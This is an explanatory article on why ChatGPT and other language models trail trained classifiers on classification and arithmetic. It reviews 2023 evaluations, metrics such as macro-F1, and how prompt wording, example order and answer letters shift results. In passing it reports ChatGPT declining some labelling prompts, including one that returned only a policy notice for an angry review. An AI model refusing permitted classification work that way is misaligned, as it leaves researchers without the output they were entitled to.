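# Why large language models struggle with classification and calculation, and what evaluations of ChatGPT and its successors show

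## How a chatbot classifies and calculates

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it estimates what is likely to come next, adds a small piece, and repeats the process with the longer passage. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, let people use such a model through a chat window. They soon tried it on tasks that other software already did well, such as sorting texts into categories and doing arithmetic. From early 2023, researchers measured its performance on these tasks, and in many of their tests it did worse than far smaller programs or the much older pocket calculator.

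Classification means sorting texts into categories. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the goal as taking a single input and returning one class from a fixed set. A typical example is the research contest SemEval-2019 Task 5. Entrants had to mark each tweet 1 if it was hate speech against women or immigrants and 0 if it was not (*Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women*, 2020). For calculation, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?"

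The correct label for each tweet comes from a person who read and judged it, whereas 48 plus 76 is 124 regardless of anyone's judgment. A language model nevertheless answers both kinds of question in the same way.

### One token after another

The model receives text as tokens, chunks that it handles as single units. A token may be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Spaces and capitals matter, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can be different tokens. Numbers are split too, in some models into groups of up to three digits.

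For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the arithmetic with a four-word vocabulary. If the network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5 as the next word after "So long and thanks for", their probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, respectively.

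The program now has to pick one token. It usually draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, because always taking the most probable token tends to produce generic and repetitive text. A setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax, controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. Unless the temperature is very low, the same question can get different answers, which is more of a problem in classification or calculation than in writing a poem.

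To turn this into a classifier, Jurafsky and Martin give the model the unfinished line *The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:* and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The same method can classify a tweet as "hateful" or "neutral". A researcher who can see the probabilities can compare the label words and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Brown and colleagues did roughly this, and for two-way questions they gave the options meaningful names such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0. Someone with only a chat window sees just the generated text, which may be a label or several sentences about how opinions differ, and has to find the label in it.

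For the sum, the model continues from the question followed by "A:". If "124" is a single token, the model generates the whole answer in one draw. A longer result takes several draws, from left to right. This loop contains no list of permitted labels and no routine for addition, apart from whatever the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, 175 billion in GPT-3) came to encode during training.

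Training starts with the same prediction task on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. At each position, the training program adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then continue training on instructions paired with good responses, and finally on people's preferences between responses. OpenAI (2022) explained at ChatGPT's launch that human trainers had written sample conversations and ranked alternative replies, and that the company had used the rankings to train the model further. It added that plausible but wrong answers were hard to remove partly because this last stage had no source of truth to check against.

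### What a trained classifier and a calculator do instead

A trained classifier does a much narrower task. Jurafsky and Martin work through a very simple one for film reviews, which uses six features of the text, including the number of approving words (3 in their sample review), the number of disapproving words (2) and whether there is an exclamation mark. The program multiplies each feature by a weight, such as 2.5 for approving words and −5.0 for disapproving ones, then adds the results and a small constant to get 0.833. The sigmoid function converts this into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. The probability that it is negative is the remaining 0.30, and the program cannot output any label besides these two.

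In practice the weights come from examples that people have labelled. The small models compared with ChatGPT in evaluations are often newer ones, BERT and its relative RoBERTa, which learn their own features. Developers take a model already trained on general text and fine-tune it, adjusting its weights on labelled examples of a single task. Brown and colleagues report that this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. They list the large version of RoBERTa at 355 million weights, about a five-hundredth as many as GPT-3.

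ChatGPT is also a trained classifier. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the next word is classification, with every word in the vocabulary as a class. ChatGPT's classes are tokens, and its training examples record what people wrote next. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned for the 2019 contest has learned from thousands of the contest's own decisions about hate speech, which reflect any unwritten habits of the annotators. A model given only a prompt has to rely on that prompt and on what "hate speech" generally means on the web.

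A calculator follows a fixed procedure rather than estimating. It works in binary, but the principle is the same as in addition on paper. A person adding 48 and 76 adds 8 and 6 to get 14, writes 4 and carries 1, then adds 4, 7 and the carried 1 to get 12, which makes the answer 124. The procedure gives the same result every time, and it works just as well on numbers nobody has added before, as long as they fit in the machine.

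### Prompts, examples and written working

Most ChatGPT users never change its weights, so they specify a classification task in the prompt instead of training the model on labelled examples. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples, such as five labelled tweets before the one to be classified. Brown and colleagues, who defined these terms for GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples because that was how many fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could process at once. Both kinds of prompt are text that the model continues, and neither changes its weights.

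Zero-shot prompting is more convenient than few-shot prompting, but Brown and colleagues thought it was in some cases "unfairly hard". They gave the example of a request to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, where even a person may not know what the table should include. The question "Is this tweet hate speech?" is similarly unclear, because it doesn't mention that the contest counted only women and immigrants as targets. Examples can help with this, though Jurafsky and Martin think their main benefit is to show the task and the form of the answer. Careful wording can also control the form of the answer. One of Jurafsky and Martin's prompts lists the choices as (P) Positive and (N) Negative and ends with an opening bracket, which makes P or N by far the most likely continuation.

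Prompts also differ in how much they let the model write before it answers. A direct answer to the sum is just "124". With written working, often called chain of thought, the model first writes something like "8 plus 6 is 14, carry 1". Users can ask for this by including solved examples that show their steps or, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes, by adding an instruction without examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) quotes the famous instruction "Let's think step by step".

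Writing out the steps helps because each token the model writes joins the text from which it predicts the next one. Once the model has written "carry 1", it can use that for the tens column. If it answers directly, it has to handle the carrying internally while computing a single token. The gain can be large on problems with several steps.

### Gold labels, accuracy and macro-F1

Sums are easy to score. Brown and colleagues accepted only the exact answer, so 123 earned no more credit than 7 would have. For texts, an evaluator compares the model's labels with gold labels, which the test set counts as correct, usually because human annotators chose them. Gold labels can be disputed. Under a literal reading of the 2019 contest's rules, a tweet that abuses some other group is labelled 0, "non-hate speech". A model that called the tweet hateful would be marked wrong, though many readers would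 agree with it. A rule like this, which the annotators followed but the label's name does not state, is an annotation convention.

Accuracy, the share of texts given the right label, is a poor measure for hate speech detection because so little of what people post is hateful. *Hate Speech Detection* (2018) describes the datasets in this field as extremely unbalanced. If 90 of 100 posts are neutral and 10 are hateful, a program that labels every post "neutral" is 90% accurate but finds none of the hateful ones.

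Two other measures expose it. Precision is the share of the posts labelled hateful that really are hateful, and recall is the share of the hateful posts that the program found. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which stays close to the lower of the two. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives an equivalent form that is easier to use here. For each class, double the number of correct labels and divide by the number of times the program used the label plus the number of times it should have:

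$$F1_{\text{neutral}} = \frac{2 \times 90}{100 + 90} \approx 0.947 \qquad F1_{\text{hateful}} = \frac{2 \times 0}{0 + 10} = 0$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, so the program gets about 0.47. Compare an imaginary filter that catches 7 of the 10 hateful posts, at the price of wrongly flagging 9 neutral ones:

| | Always "neutral" | Imaginary filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
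| F1, neutral | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| F1, hateful | 0 | 0.54 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

By accuracy the useless program wins. By macro-F1 it loses clearly, which is why so many evaluations of classification report macro-F1.

Macro-F1 still needs careful reading. The 0.47 here is the score of a program that always answers "neutral", though it looks like nearly half marks. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) sensibly shows the macro-F1 of "always hate", "never hate" and a coin toss alongside the results for real models. Scores from different test sets are also hard to compare. The imaginary filter, with the same rates of hits and false alarms, would get 0.80 on a set with 50 posts of each kind. The name also covers two formulas, as *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) found. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other averages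 precision and recall over the classes before combining them. Both give 0.47 for the program that always answers "neutral", but on unbalanced data they can differ widely and even rank classifiers differently. The 2019 paper recommends the first formula.

### Which model "ChatGPT" was

ChatGPT is a product whose underlying model has changed. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) dates the launch to November 30, 2022. The product then used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 series model. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it was also trained first to predict the next token and then on human feedback. OpenAI did not disclose its size or training data.

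Researchers have used the name "ChatGPT" loosely. *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2023) applies it to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the product as running on either. A score for "ChatGPT" therefore means little without the model's version, or at least the date of the test.

Reasoning models, which came later, changed what a test question measures because they produce long written working before they answer. On OpenAI's models, much of this working is hidden from the user. OpenAI calls the hidden part reasoning tokens and charges for them as output. If an evaluator asks for the number alone, a reply of "124" looks like a direct answer but may follow a great deal of working.

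Language models are now generally part of larger systems that also search the web, run specialized computations and call other software, as LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* describes. If the system hands 48 plus 76 to a calculator, a correct answer shows that the model recognised a sum, copied the right numbers and reported the result, but it doesn't show whether the network can add. No tool can label the tweet as reliably. A system could look up the contest's rules or call a classifier trained on its labels, but it could be sure of the gold label only by opening the annotators' file.

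## ChatGPT on 25 language tasks in 2023

Most early tests of ChatGPT covered a single task, often question answering or summarising, and people usually judged the replies by hand. Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none*, tested it on 25 tasks with gold labels or known answers and compared each score with that of the best existing system they could find. ChatGPT did worse on all 25 tasks, by about 25% on average. The losses ranged from 4% to 71%, so the average depends on which tasks were included.

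The group, at Wrocław University of Science and Technology in Poland, picked many tasks on which it expected ChatGPT to do badly. OpenAI had recruited annotators who tended to agree with one another for a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the group suspected that a model trained this way would struggle with texts that people interpret differently. Sixteen of the 25 tasks are what the paper calls pragmatic, which means that the answer depends on how a reader takes the text. They include tasks on offensive comments, humour, sarcasm and emotion. The other nine are semantic tasks, where the answer lies in the text itself, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nearly all 25 are classification tasks, but one set of reading questions and one of school maths problems call for a short phrase or a number.

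The count of 25 somewhat overstates the variety of the tasks, because five of them use Reddit comments from the same dataset, GoEmotions, whose annotators chose among 27 emotions and "neutral". In one of the five, ChatGPT has to predict the combined labels of all annotators. In the other four, it has to predict which emotions one particular annotator picked, with zero, one, two or three of that person's earlier labels in the prompt.

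### How the group collected the answers

Each prompt contained an instruction, the allowed labels and the text. For aggressive comments on Wikipedia, the instruction began, "Which one of the attributes: 'aggressive', 'non-aggressive' describes a given text?" It then asked for the answer as a Python list, which a script can read easily. For GoEmotions, the prompt also gave the number of emotions in the gold label, which is an advantage because nobody sorting new comments would know that number.

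OpenAI did not yet sell automated access to ChatGPT, so the group used an unofficial program to send prompts through up to 20 ordinary accounts. OpenAI temporarily blocked an account after about 50 prompts in an hour, which limited the group to 2,000 to 3,000 prompts a day across all accounts. The 25 tasks took 35,142 prompts, and the group analysed more than 49,000 responses including later experiments. To limit the number of prompts, it often used only a sample of the test data, such as 1,000 of the 23,153 comments in the aggression test set.

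Many prompts shared one conversation, so ChatGPT could still see earlier texts when it answered. This seems to have had little effect. On the reading questions, the F1 score was 69.2 in the original run, 68.7 in a repeat a week later, and 67.2 with a new conversation for each prompt.

To compare ChatGPT with existing systems, the group ran the best system it could obtain on each of 14 tasks and used published scores for the other 11. Most of these systems were trained on labelled examples from the task itself. But the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical comes from work on few-shot learning, so "best trained system" is not quite accurate for all 25.

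### Losses from 4% to 71%

The paper measures how far ChatGPT fell short as a share of the best system's score:

$$\text{Loss} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{best system} - \text{ChatGPT}}{\text{best system}}$$

On spam text messages the best system had a macro-F1 of 99.42 and ChatGPT 82.67. The gap is 16.75 points, and 16.75 divided by 99.42 gives a loss of 16.85%. Nine of the 25 results show the range:

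| Task | ChatGPT | Best system | Gap in points | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 88.1 | 92.1 | 4.0 | 4.4% |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (accuracy) | 80.8 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 6.5% |
| Aggressive comments | 69.1 | 74.5 | 5.4 | 7.2% |
| Spam | 82.7 | 99.4 | 16.8 | 16.9% |
| Emotions in Polish opinions | 53.2 | 68.0 | 14.8 | 21.8% |
| Sentiment of Polish reviews | 44.1 | 76.4 | 32.4 | 42.3% |
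| Choosing an emoji for a tweet | 18.2 | 32.2 | 14.0 | 43.5% |
| GoEmotions, combined labels | 25.6 | 52.8 | 27.2 | 51.6% |
| GoEmotions, one annotator, one past label | 19.0 | 66.1 | 47.1 | 71.3% |

Over all 25 tasks, the best systems averaged 73.7 and ChatGPT 56.5. ChatGPT's average loss was 25.5%. It was 52.6% on the eight tasks the group counts as emotional, which include the Polish reviews and the emojis, and 12.8% on the other 17. GoEmotions is counted five times, and leaving out its four single-annotator versions lowers the overall average loss to 17.9%.

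Kocoń and colleagues also conclude that ChatGPT lost more on harder tasks. They define difficulty as 100 minus the best system's score, and find a correlation of 0.46 between difficulty and loss, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. But both quantities depend on the best system's score. Loss is the gap in points divided by that score, so a low score makes the loss look large. ChatGPT trailed by 5.8 points on spotting unhealthy conversation and by 5.6 on grammar, yet its losses were 11.3% and 6.5%, because the best system scored only 51.0 on the first task. Correlating difficulty with the gap in points gives only about 0.2 across the same 25 tasks. Sarcasm in tweets was among the hardest tasks by the paper's definition, and ChatGPT's loss there was just 6.9%. The evidence that ChatGPT is especially weak on emotion is much better than the evidence that it generally loses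 more on harder tasks.

GPT-4 appeared while the group was still working on the paper. Users could send it only 25 prompts every three hours, so the group tried five tasks, with the same prompts as before:

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 88.1 | 91.3 | 92.1 |
| What does the pronoun refer to? (accuracy) | 81.7 | 91.6 | 97.9 |
| Reading questions | 69.2 | 76.3 | 90.8 |
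| GoEmotions, combined labels | 25.6 | 23.1 | 52.8 |
| Sentiment of Polish reviews | 44.1 | 41.0 | 76.4 |

GPT-4 came much closer than ChatGPT to the best systems on the semantic tasks but did slightly worse than ChatGPT on both emotional tasks. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern suggests that ChatGPT did not fail at GoEmotions for lack of general ability. If it had, one would expect GPT-4 to do at least a little better.

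### A person's own past labels

ChatGPT may struggle with emotion tasks because people label emotions differently and a model cannot guess whose view the gold label records. On the single-annotator versions of GoEmotions, which test this idea, its accuracy was 4.08 points higher with three of the annotator's earlier labels in the prompt than with none. Its macro-F1 did not improve, and was 23.7 with no past labels, 19.0 with one, 20.3 with two and 23.4 with three. Three examples can show little about how someone uses 28 labels, and since macro-F1 counts rare emotions as much as common ones, the past labels probably helped only with the common ones.

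Past labels looked more useful on two simpler datasets. With them, ChatGPT's macro-F1 rose from 69.1 to 72.6 on aggressive comments and from 45.2 to 54.0 on unhealthy conversation. Trained systems gained more from knowing the annotator, reaching 81.0 and 70.9, so ChatGPT fell further behind them.

### Answers outside the list

ChatGPT sometimes ignored the list of labels. For the comment "I will do what I must", it answered "determination", which is not a GoEmotions label, and added a note saying it had inferred the word from the text. It also misspelled labels ("negaitiv"), wrapped them in whole sentences, or declined to answer. It responded to one angry hostel review with only a notice that the content might violate OpenAI's policy.

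The group corrected typing errors and extracted labels from sentences by hand. Few answers needed this on most tasks, but 35% did on the unhealthy conversation task. The group marked answers that fitted no label as "none" and left them out of the scoring. This favors ChatGPT, since anyone using it to sort real comments would have to count those answers as failures. The effect is small here, because only 177 of the 35,142 prompts (0.5%) produced such answers.

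Other researchers also found that ChatGPT, unlike a trained classifier, did not always choose one of the allowed labels. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, told it to label film reviews with exactly "positive" or "negative", and it still sometimes answered "neutral" or "mixed". Amin, Cambria and Schuller (2023), in *Will Affective Computing Emerge From Foundation Models and General Artificial Intelligence?*, found that ChatGPT often replied to a direct question by saying it had too little information. They had to ask "What is your guess" and tell it that the answer did not have to be correct.

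### Where ChatGPT won

These two evaluations and a third from 2023 support the Wrocław group's general conclusion that ChatGPT did many tasks decently but seldom matched the best trained model. ChatGPT also outperformed other models in some of these evaluations' comparisons, mostly against smaller ones.

*Can ChatGPT Understand Too?* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with four fine-tuned models, the smaller and larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. ChatGPT averaged 78.7, almost level with the smaller BERT at 79.2 and well below the larger RoBERTa at 87.8. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy of 88% beat all four. Zhong and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT outperforms such models on inference "by a large margin", but its results on MNLI, a second inference test, were mixed.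 It ranked first of the five models on one of the test's two parts (89.3%) and last on the other (81.3%).

RTE is also the task on which Kocoń and colleagues found their smallest loss. On the full set of sentence pairs, ChatGPT's accuracy was 83.8% in Zhong and colleagues' test and 85.9% in Qin and colleagues' test. Kocoń and colleagues measured macro-F1 instead, and ChatGPT scored 88.1. The three groups used different prompts and did not all test the same version of ChatGPT. Whether ChatGPT did better than another model depended mostly on which model it was compared with. Qin and colleagues compared it with a fine-tuned version of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, which scored 95.8%.

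The same thing happened with MuTual, a test that asks for the sensible next reply in a dialogue. Qin and colleagues, who used 20 datasets in all, report 76.2% for ChatGPT, ahead of fine-tuned BERT (65.7%) and RoBERTa (69.5%). The best system trained for the task reached 93.5%. They also list ChatGPT as ahead of fine-tuning on two sets of maths word problems, but the "fine-tuning" scores there come from other large models given solved examples in the prompt, so the comparison shows only that ChatGPT beat other prompted models.

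In Amin and colleagues' sentiment test, ChatGPT labelled 85.5% of 359 tweets correctly, almost the same as the 85.0% for a RoBERTa model trained on 1.44 million labelled tweets. This is impressive for a model with no training on the task, especially since the prompt offered "neutral" as an option when every correct label was positive or negative.

### Where it lost badly

In Microsoft's MRPC test, a model must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. ChatGPT recognised 88% of the true paraphrases, the same share as the smaller BERT, but only 44% of the pairs that were not paraphrases, against BERT's 92%. In the mistakes that Zhong and colleagues show, ChatGPT judged that two sentences had the same meaning when both reported a fall (or a rise) in some value but gave different figures. The prompt used the phrase "the same semantics" without explaining how much difference in detail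 was allowed, whereas BERT had been trained on thousands of pairs that showed this.

In named entity recognition, a program marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. ChatGPT had an F1 of 53.2 on a standard news collection, compared with 94.6 for the best trained system. It scored 87.2 for people's names but only 4.1 for "miscellaneous" names. Here too, the label's name gives little indication of what it covers. In one case reported by Qin and colleagues, ChatGPT marked "Bowling" as miscellaneous, although it was not an entity according to the gold label.

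ChatGPT also scored below RoBERTa on personality, but on one of the five traits, openness, RoBERTa's lead came from having learned which answer was common. Amin and colleagues used transcripts of 15-second videos and asked for a "low" or "high" on each trait. ChatGPT was right between 45% and 57% of the time, and RoBERTa between 62% and 67%. Both models had little evidence to work with, since they had only the words, while the annotators had watched the videos. For openness, 333 of the 509 speakers had the gold label "high", so answering "high" every time would have scored 65.4%. RoBERTa scored 66.0%. If the share of correct answers is averaged over the two labels, so that each counts equally, RoBERTa gets 50.9% and ChatGPT 50.1%, about the same as random guessing. RoBERTa kept a clear lead on extraversion and neuroticism by this fairer measure as well.

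### Is the gap real?

Some of the differences in these papers are too small to mean anything. Zhong and colleagues tested 25 texts per label, so each RTE pair counted for two percentage points, and ChatGPT's lead of 88% to 84% over the larger RoBERTa was a difference of two pairs. The difference between 85.5% and 85.0% in Amin and colleagues' paper was two tweets. GPT-4's gain of almost ten points on pronouns in the Wrocław test was seven more correct answers out of 71. In GoEmotions, the rarest emotion occurs six times in the 5,427 test comments, so the group's sample of 1,000 would contain it about once, yet it makes up one twenty-eighth of the macro-F1. But the gaps of 16.8 points on more than 1,100 text messages and 41 points on named entities are too large to be due to chance.

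Using a single prompt per task is a more serious weakness. When the Wrocław group tried other wordings on the Polish reviews, the best one raised ChatGPT's score from 44.1 to 58.9, closing nearly half of the gap. On RTE, every alternative wording lowered the score.

ChatGPT might also have seen some of the test questions and answers during training. OpenAI did not disclose its training data, and many of these datasets had been on the web for years. Liu and colleagues think the training data very likely included benchmark data. Kocoń and colleagues rated the chance that ChatGPT had been trained on each dataset from 0 (impossible) to 3 (highly probable), and gave 13 of the 25 a 3. They also asked ChatGPT, but its answers are poor evidence because a model cannot look up what it was trained on. Somewhat inconsistently, their introduction says ChatGPT had very likely not been trained on most of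 the datasets, since it did worse than the best systems on all of them.

They report that ChatGPT lost less on the datasets it had probably seen. The average loss was 14.9% on the 13 datasets rated most likely to have been seen and 38.0% on the ten rated 2. However, those ten include the four single-annotator versions of GoEmotions, and without them the figure is 19.7%. They also tested ChatGPT on their own unpublished Polish emotion dataset, which it cannot have trained on, and the loss of 21.8% was the smallest of all eight emotional tasks. These results are weak evidence that earlier exposure helped. Liu and colleagues do note that ChatGPT generalised poorly to newly collected data. This could be because it had memorised old tests, but the new data may simply be harder.

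Leaked answers would have raised ChatGPT's scores, so they could explain a narrow loss or a win on an old benchmark like RTE, but not its large losses elsewhere.

The better explanation is that its rivals had trained on the datasets that supplied the test questions, so they had learned the annotators' habits and how common each label was. ChatGPT had to guess both. The suicide dataset that Amin and colleagues used is an extreme case, because its posts were labelled by forum and nobody judged them individually. Posts from the Reddit forums "SuicideWatch" and "depression" counted as suicidal, and posts from "teenagers" as not suicidal. RoBERTa could learn to tell the forums apart and was right 97.4% of the time. ChatGPT had to guess whether the writer had "a suicide tendency" and was right 92.7% of the time, the same as a simple program that counts words.

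Adding solved examples to the prompt improved ChatGPT's results on GLUE, as we would expect if missing examples were the problem. With five examples that included written reasoning, Zhong and colleagues raised its average from 78.7 to 86.2, above the larger BERT and within two points of the larger RoBERTa. The reasoning probably accounts for part of this gain, since five examples without it raised the average only to 83.8.

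Kocoń and colleagues also checked the gold labels. From each of four datasets, they took 100 texts on which ChatGPT and the annotators disagreed, and asked experts, including a psychologist and a linguist, to decide which labels were acceptable. The experts could accept both labels if the text allowed both readings.

| Dataset | Annotators' label acceptable | ChatGPT's label acceptable |
|---|---|---|
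| Aggressive comments | 68% | 51% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69% | 55% |
| GoEmotions | 61% | 73% |
| Unhealthy conversation | 43% | 81% |

On GoEmotions, where ChatGPT lost by more than half, the experts accepted its answer more often than the official one. A good part of that loss therefore reflects disagreement about what a comment expresses, and a low macro-F1 on this dataset is weak evidence that a model misreads emotions. But on the aggression and tweet datasets, the experts rejected nearly half of ChatGPT's disputed labels and sided with the annotators more often. ChatGPT tended to read texts too negatively. It called 83 tweets negative that people had labelled positive, and made the opposite mistake only 27 times. Unwritten conventions don't easily explain the spam result either, because people mostly agree on what spam is and the best system was almost perfect.

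## How wording, order and format change the label

When the Wrocław group reworded its prompt for the Polish reviews, ChatGPT's score rose by almost 15 points. Researchers had already seen larger swings in GPT-3. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues had it label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with four labelled examples in the prompt. Depending only on the order of those four examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 93.4%, close to the best trained classifiers.

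Those figures come from a small version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights. With only two example reviews in the prompt, its accuracy was 88.5% when the bad review came first and 51.3% when the good one did.

### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues trace these swings to three biases, each of which favours certain answers whatever the text says.

GPT-3 tended to repeat the most frequent label in the prompt, so giving it one example can be worse than giving it none. On a task of sorting texts into 14 topics, the small model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because it often repeated that example's topic.

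It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of the reviews negative, although only half of them were. This bias explains why order matters. The worse of the two-example prompts ended with a negative review and scored 51.3%, about what a model would get by almost always answering "negative".

The last bias is towards words that are common in the training text. Among the 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test set contained equal numbers of each. Renaming a category can therefore change how often a model uses it. A model can also default to one answer on yes/no arithmetic questions, in which case its accuracy depends on how often that answer is correct.

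### Dividing out the bias

To measure the combined bias, Zhao and colleagues keep the prompt as it is but replace the text with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give "positive" and "negative" 50% each. In one of their prompts, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. They then divide each label's probability for a real text, $p_i$, by its probability for the empty input, $b_i$. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives

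$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i/b_i}{\sum_j p_j/b_j}$$

Suppose the empty input gives probabilities of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and a review gives 0.6 and 0.4. Without correction, the label is "positive". Dividing the review's probabilities by those for the empty input gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61, so the label flips to "negative". This makes sense because the review lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.7 to 0.6.

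With two labels, the correction moves the cut-off for "positive", here from 0.5 to 0.7. For one of the film-review prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that the ideal cut-off was 0.68, at which GPT-3 would have been 94% accurate. Moving the cut-off helps only if the model already ranks the reviews well, as GPT-3 did with this prompt.

Zhao and colleagues call their method contextual calibration, but it differs from calibration in the usual sense, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They tested it with several randomly chosen sets of examples per task, and these are some of the average accuracies:

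| Task | GPT-3 version | Examples in prompt | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | 175 billion weights | 0 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| Topic of a news item | 175 billion | 4 | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| Film reviews | 2.7 billion | 4 | 59.1% | 79.9% |
| Film reviews | 175 billion | 4 | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 175 billion | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |

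The gains are largest where the uncorrected model did badly, and there may be none, as the last row shows. Results also depend on the choice of empty input. On film reviews with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with the word "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters, so these inputs are not equally neutral. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which a chat window does not show.

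### Colons, spaces and capital letters

The layout of a prompt can matter as much as its examples. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues kept the instructions and examples fixed and changed only formatting that doesn't affect meaning, such as colons, spaces, line breaks, capitals and the numbering of options. They used 53 tasks, 34 of them classification and 19 multiple choice. In one task, sorting passages into four kinds of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In another, writing "comment" and "answer" in lowercase instead of capitals raised it from 61.4% to 71.4%.

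Their main measure is the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. With ten random formats per task, the median spread across several open models was 7.5 points, and the largest spread for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. For GPT-3.5, they searched 320 formats per task and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

A spread compares extremes, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. Sclar and colleagues altered one detail at a time. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the allowed options, only 11% of the changes moved accuracy by five percentage points or more. When they checked whether the generated text began with the right answer, as they had to with GPT-3.5, 24% did. Part of GPT-3.5's spread may therefore come from answers in the wrong form.

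Differences of this size can still decide which model looks better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse the lead by at least two points. GPT-3.5's median spread is large enough to undo ChatGPT's narrow wins in the 2023 evaluations, but it would not normally close a gap like the 16.8 points on spam. No format was best for every model, and improving a format one small step at a time worked no better than chance, which makes it harder to search automatically for better prompts.

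### The letter in front of the answer

Many evaluators label the options A, B, C and D and ask for a letter, which keeps answers short and easy to score. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models this way. In one experiment they moved every correct answer in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, to the same letter:

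| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |

With the correct answers at A, Meta's LLaMA-30B beat GPT-3.5, although it was 14 points behind in the original order.

To test whether the models preferred certain letters or certain places in the list, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B could stand in front of any option, and in another test removed them and had GPT-3.5 write out its chosen answer. They measured how much its accuracy varied with the letter or place of the correct answer, with 0 meaning no variation. The measure was 5.5 originally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so GPT-3.5's preference was mostly for the letters. Some of the other models also preferred certain places in the list, and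 removing the letters usually made the models less accurate.

Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order did not help (6.1), and letting it reason first helped only a little (4.5). Zheng and colleagues correct the bias in a similar way to Zhao and colleagues, but estimate it from real questions. On about 5% of the questions, they move the options through all the letters to estimate how much the model favours each letter, whatever option it labels. They then divide the model's probabilities for the letters by that estimate on the remaining questions.

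For GPT-3.5, Zheng and colleagues counted the first token of the reply as the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) questions this common practice because newer models often give more nuanced replies. It argues that models trained to follow instructions are more robust than tests based on the first token suggest.

The answer letters still matter for small open models that people might use for content moderation. *Safety-Flag* (2026) asked such models whether to flag a text, then swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag". On a benchmark of ethical judgments, Google's Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless texts and missed 6% of the harmful ones. After the swap, it wrongly flagged 4% and missed 46%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B changed much less in most of the tests. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

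### "Classify" or "rate"

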